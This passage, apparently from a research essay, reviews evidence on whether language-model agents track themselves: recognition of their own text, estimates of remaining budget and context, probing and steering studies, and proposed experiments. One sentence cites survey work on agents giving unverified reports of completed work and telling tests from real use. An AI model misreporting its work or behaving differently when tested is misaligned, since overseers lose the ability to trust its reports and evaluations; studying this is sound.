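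Asvin G. and Lindsey reply that this later training typically adjusts only the Assistant's outputs, which could change how the model relates to that character. Their evidence is that a model's uncertainty drops when it reads its own text. The drop also occurred when they told every model to play a pirate or a scientist, so it isn't limited to the default Assistant. But in the model they tested with different characters, uncertainty was lowest when the model both wrote and read the text as the default Assistant.

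The order in which the effect appeared doesn't fit well with the argument from embodied agents. In OLMo-3, it first appeared after training on example replies, and only for text in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning then widened the gap. The first two stages didn't train the model on its own fresh outputs, so recognition began before the model had practice in acting and observing the results. The widening during reinforcement learning fits the argument better, but more training of any kind could also have caused it. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test agentic tasks, in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool outputs.

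### When the input is enough

Success on a long job is little evidence that an agent represents itself. A prompt that states how many calls remain removes the need for an internal count. Sight may likewise have removed navigation agents' need for a learned map, since the sighted agents' memories held no clear sign of one. An agent may also succeed with purely egocentric information. To work through a to-do list, for example, it needs the next unfinished item but doesn't have to represent who finished the others. Even the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees only a model of what actions do, which need not include the agent.

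*Context Language Models* (2026) tested how well three models estimate the amount of context they have used, in tokens, by giving each the same 50 inputs of different lengths. Claude-4.6-Sonnet tended to underestimate, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate. Stating token counts in the prompt improved the estimates, especially when the counts appeared near where the model had to answer. The study concludes that the models had limited awareness of context length when inputs were long.

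This is some evidence against the idea that current training already teaches models to track their context. But a model may encode a number internally without being able to report it, and training may never have penalised these models for misjudging how much space they had left.

### Predictions that differ

Several experiments could test whether a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from acting or from text, prompts and familiarity with its own style. The second column gives the results expected if acting teaches a model to track itself, and the third gives those expected if the other explanations are right.

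| Experiment | Acting teaches self-tracking | Other explanations | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe for the remaining budget, with the budget missing from the prompt, before and after agentic training | Clear improvement, mainly if running out was costly | Little change | No; remaining answer length is the closest |
| Alter the represented budget | The agent finishes too early or too late | No change | No; only for answer length |
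| Follow recognition of a model's own text through training | Appears or grows when the model learns from its own actions | Appears with training on example replies | Yes, outside agentic jobs; it appears early and grows later |
| Ask who changed a shared file, after removing names from the log | Better if others changed files during training | No better than guessing from style | No |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on self-knowledge in such agents as sparse. It cites behavioural work on unverified reports of completed work and on whether agents can tell a test from real use, but lists no studies of their internal activity on this topic. (The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues probed for an agent's position, but its prompt always showed that position.)

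The budget experiment needs more than one call limit, because if every run had the same limit, a probe could compute the calls left from a count of the calls made. One kind of job could always allow 20 calls and another 40, with neither number given in the prompt. A probe fitted to these runs could still learn the two limits itself, so researchers could fit it to other runs, whose prompts state a variety of limits, and then apply it to the runs whose prompts omit them. After ten calls, the probe should output 10 for the first kind of job and 30 for the second, but only if the agent experienced those limits in training.

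To test whether an agent uses its internal encoding of the remaining budget, one could copy the activity that encodes it from a run with two calls left into a run with fifteen left. An agent that relies on this activity should hurry to submit. If the agent carries on as before, that would be only weak evidence that it doesn't use the encoding, because the model can recount its calls from the transcript.

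### How many tokens are left to write

The closest existing experiment concerns a simpler quantity, the number of tokens remaining in a model's answer. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict this number in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on counting exercises, mathematics and other questions. The experiment involved no agentic training.

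For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics problems, always guessing the same number of remaining tokens gave an average error of 70 tokens. The error was 44 for a probe that estimated the answer's length before the answer began and then counted down, and 37 for a probe that made a new estimate from the model's activity at every token. Across all models and datasets, the per-token probe clearly beat the countdown probe in 13 of 20 cases, so the activity often contained information that the first estimate lacked. Probes trained on shuffled labels did little better than constant guessing.

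Some of this may represent the problem rather than the model's own future. Harder problems take longer to answer, and on the same mathematics problems, the length and wording of the question alone gave about half of the improvement in prediction available before the answer began. The decoders that predicted what would happen to OpenAI Five's heroes had a similar weakness.

In another model, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait" and fell slightly at comparable points without that word. The probe might have learned only that "Wait" tends to come well before the end of an answer, so the rise doesn't show that the model had noticed a mistake and expected more work.

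Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations while it wrote. At the layer they chose after trying three, this changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on the sign and size of the added vector. At an earlier layer, steering that should have lengthened the answers shortened them. The researchers didn't compare these effects with those of random directions, and they point out that steering shows only that the direction can affect length. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering.

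These results make the budget prediction harder to confirm. Chat models encode roughly how much they have left to write, and an agent that paces itself well will have little left to do when it has little budget left. A probe for remaining budget could therefore succeed by reading the amount of work remaining. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare runs at the same stage of the same job under different limits. Merzouk and colleagues' data can't provide this comparison because the researchers excluded every answer that reached the 1,024-token cutoff, and those were the only answers that ended because of a limit rather than because the model had finished.
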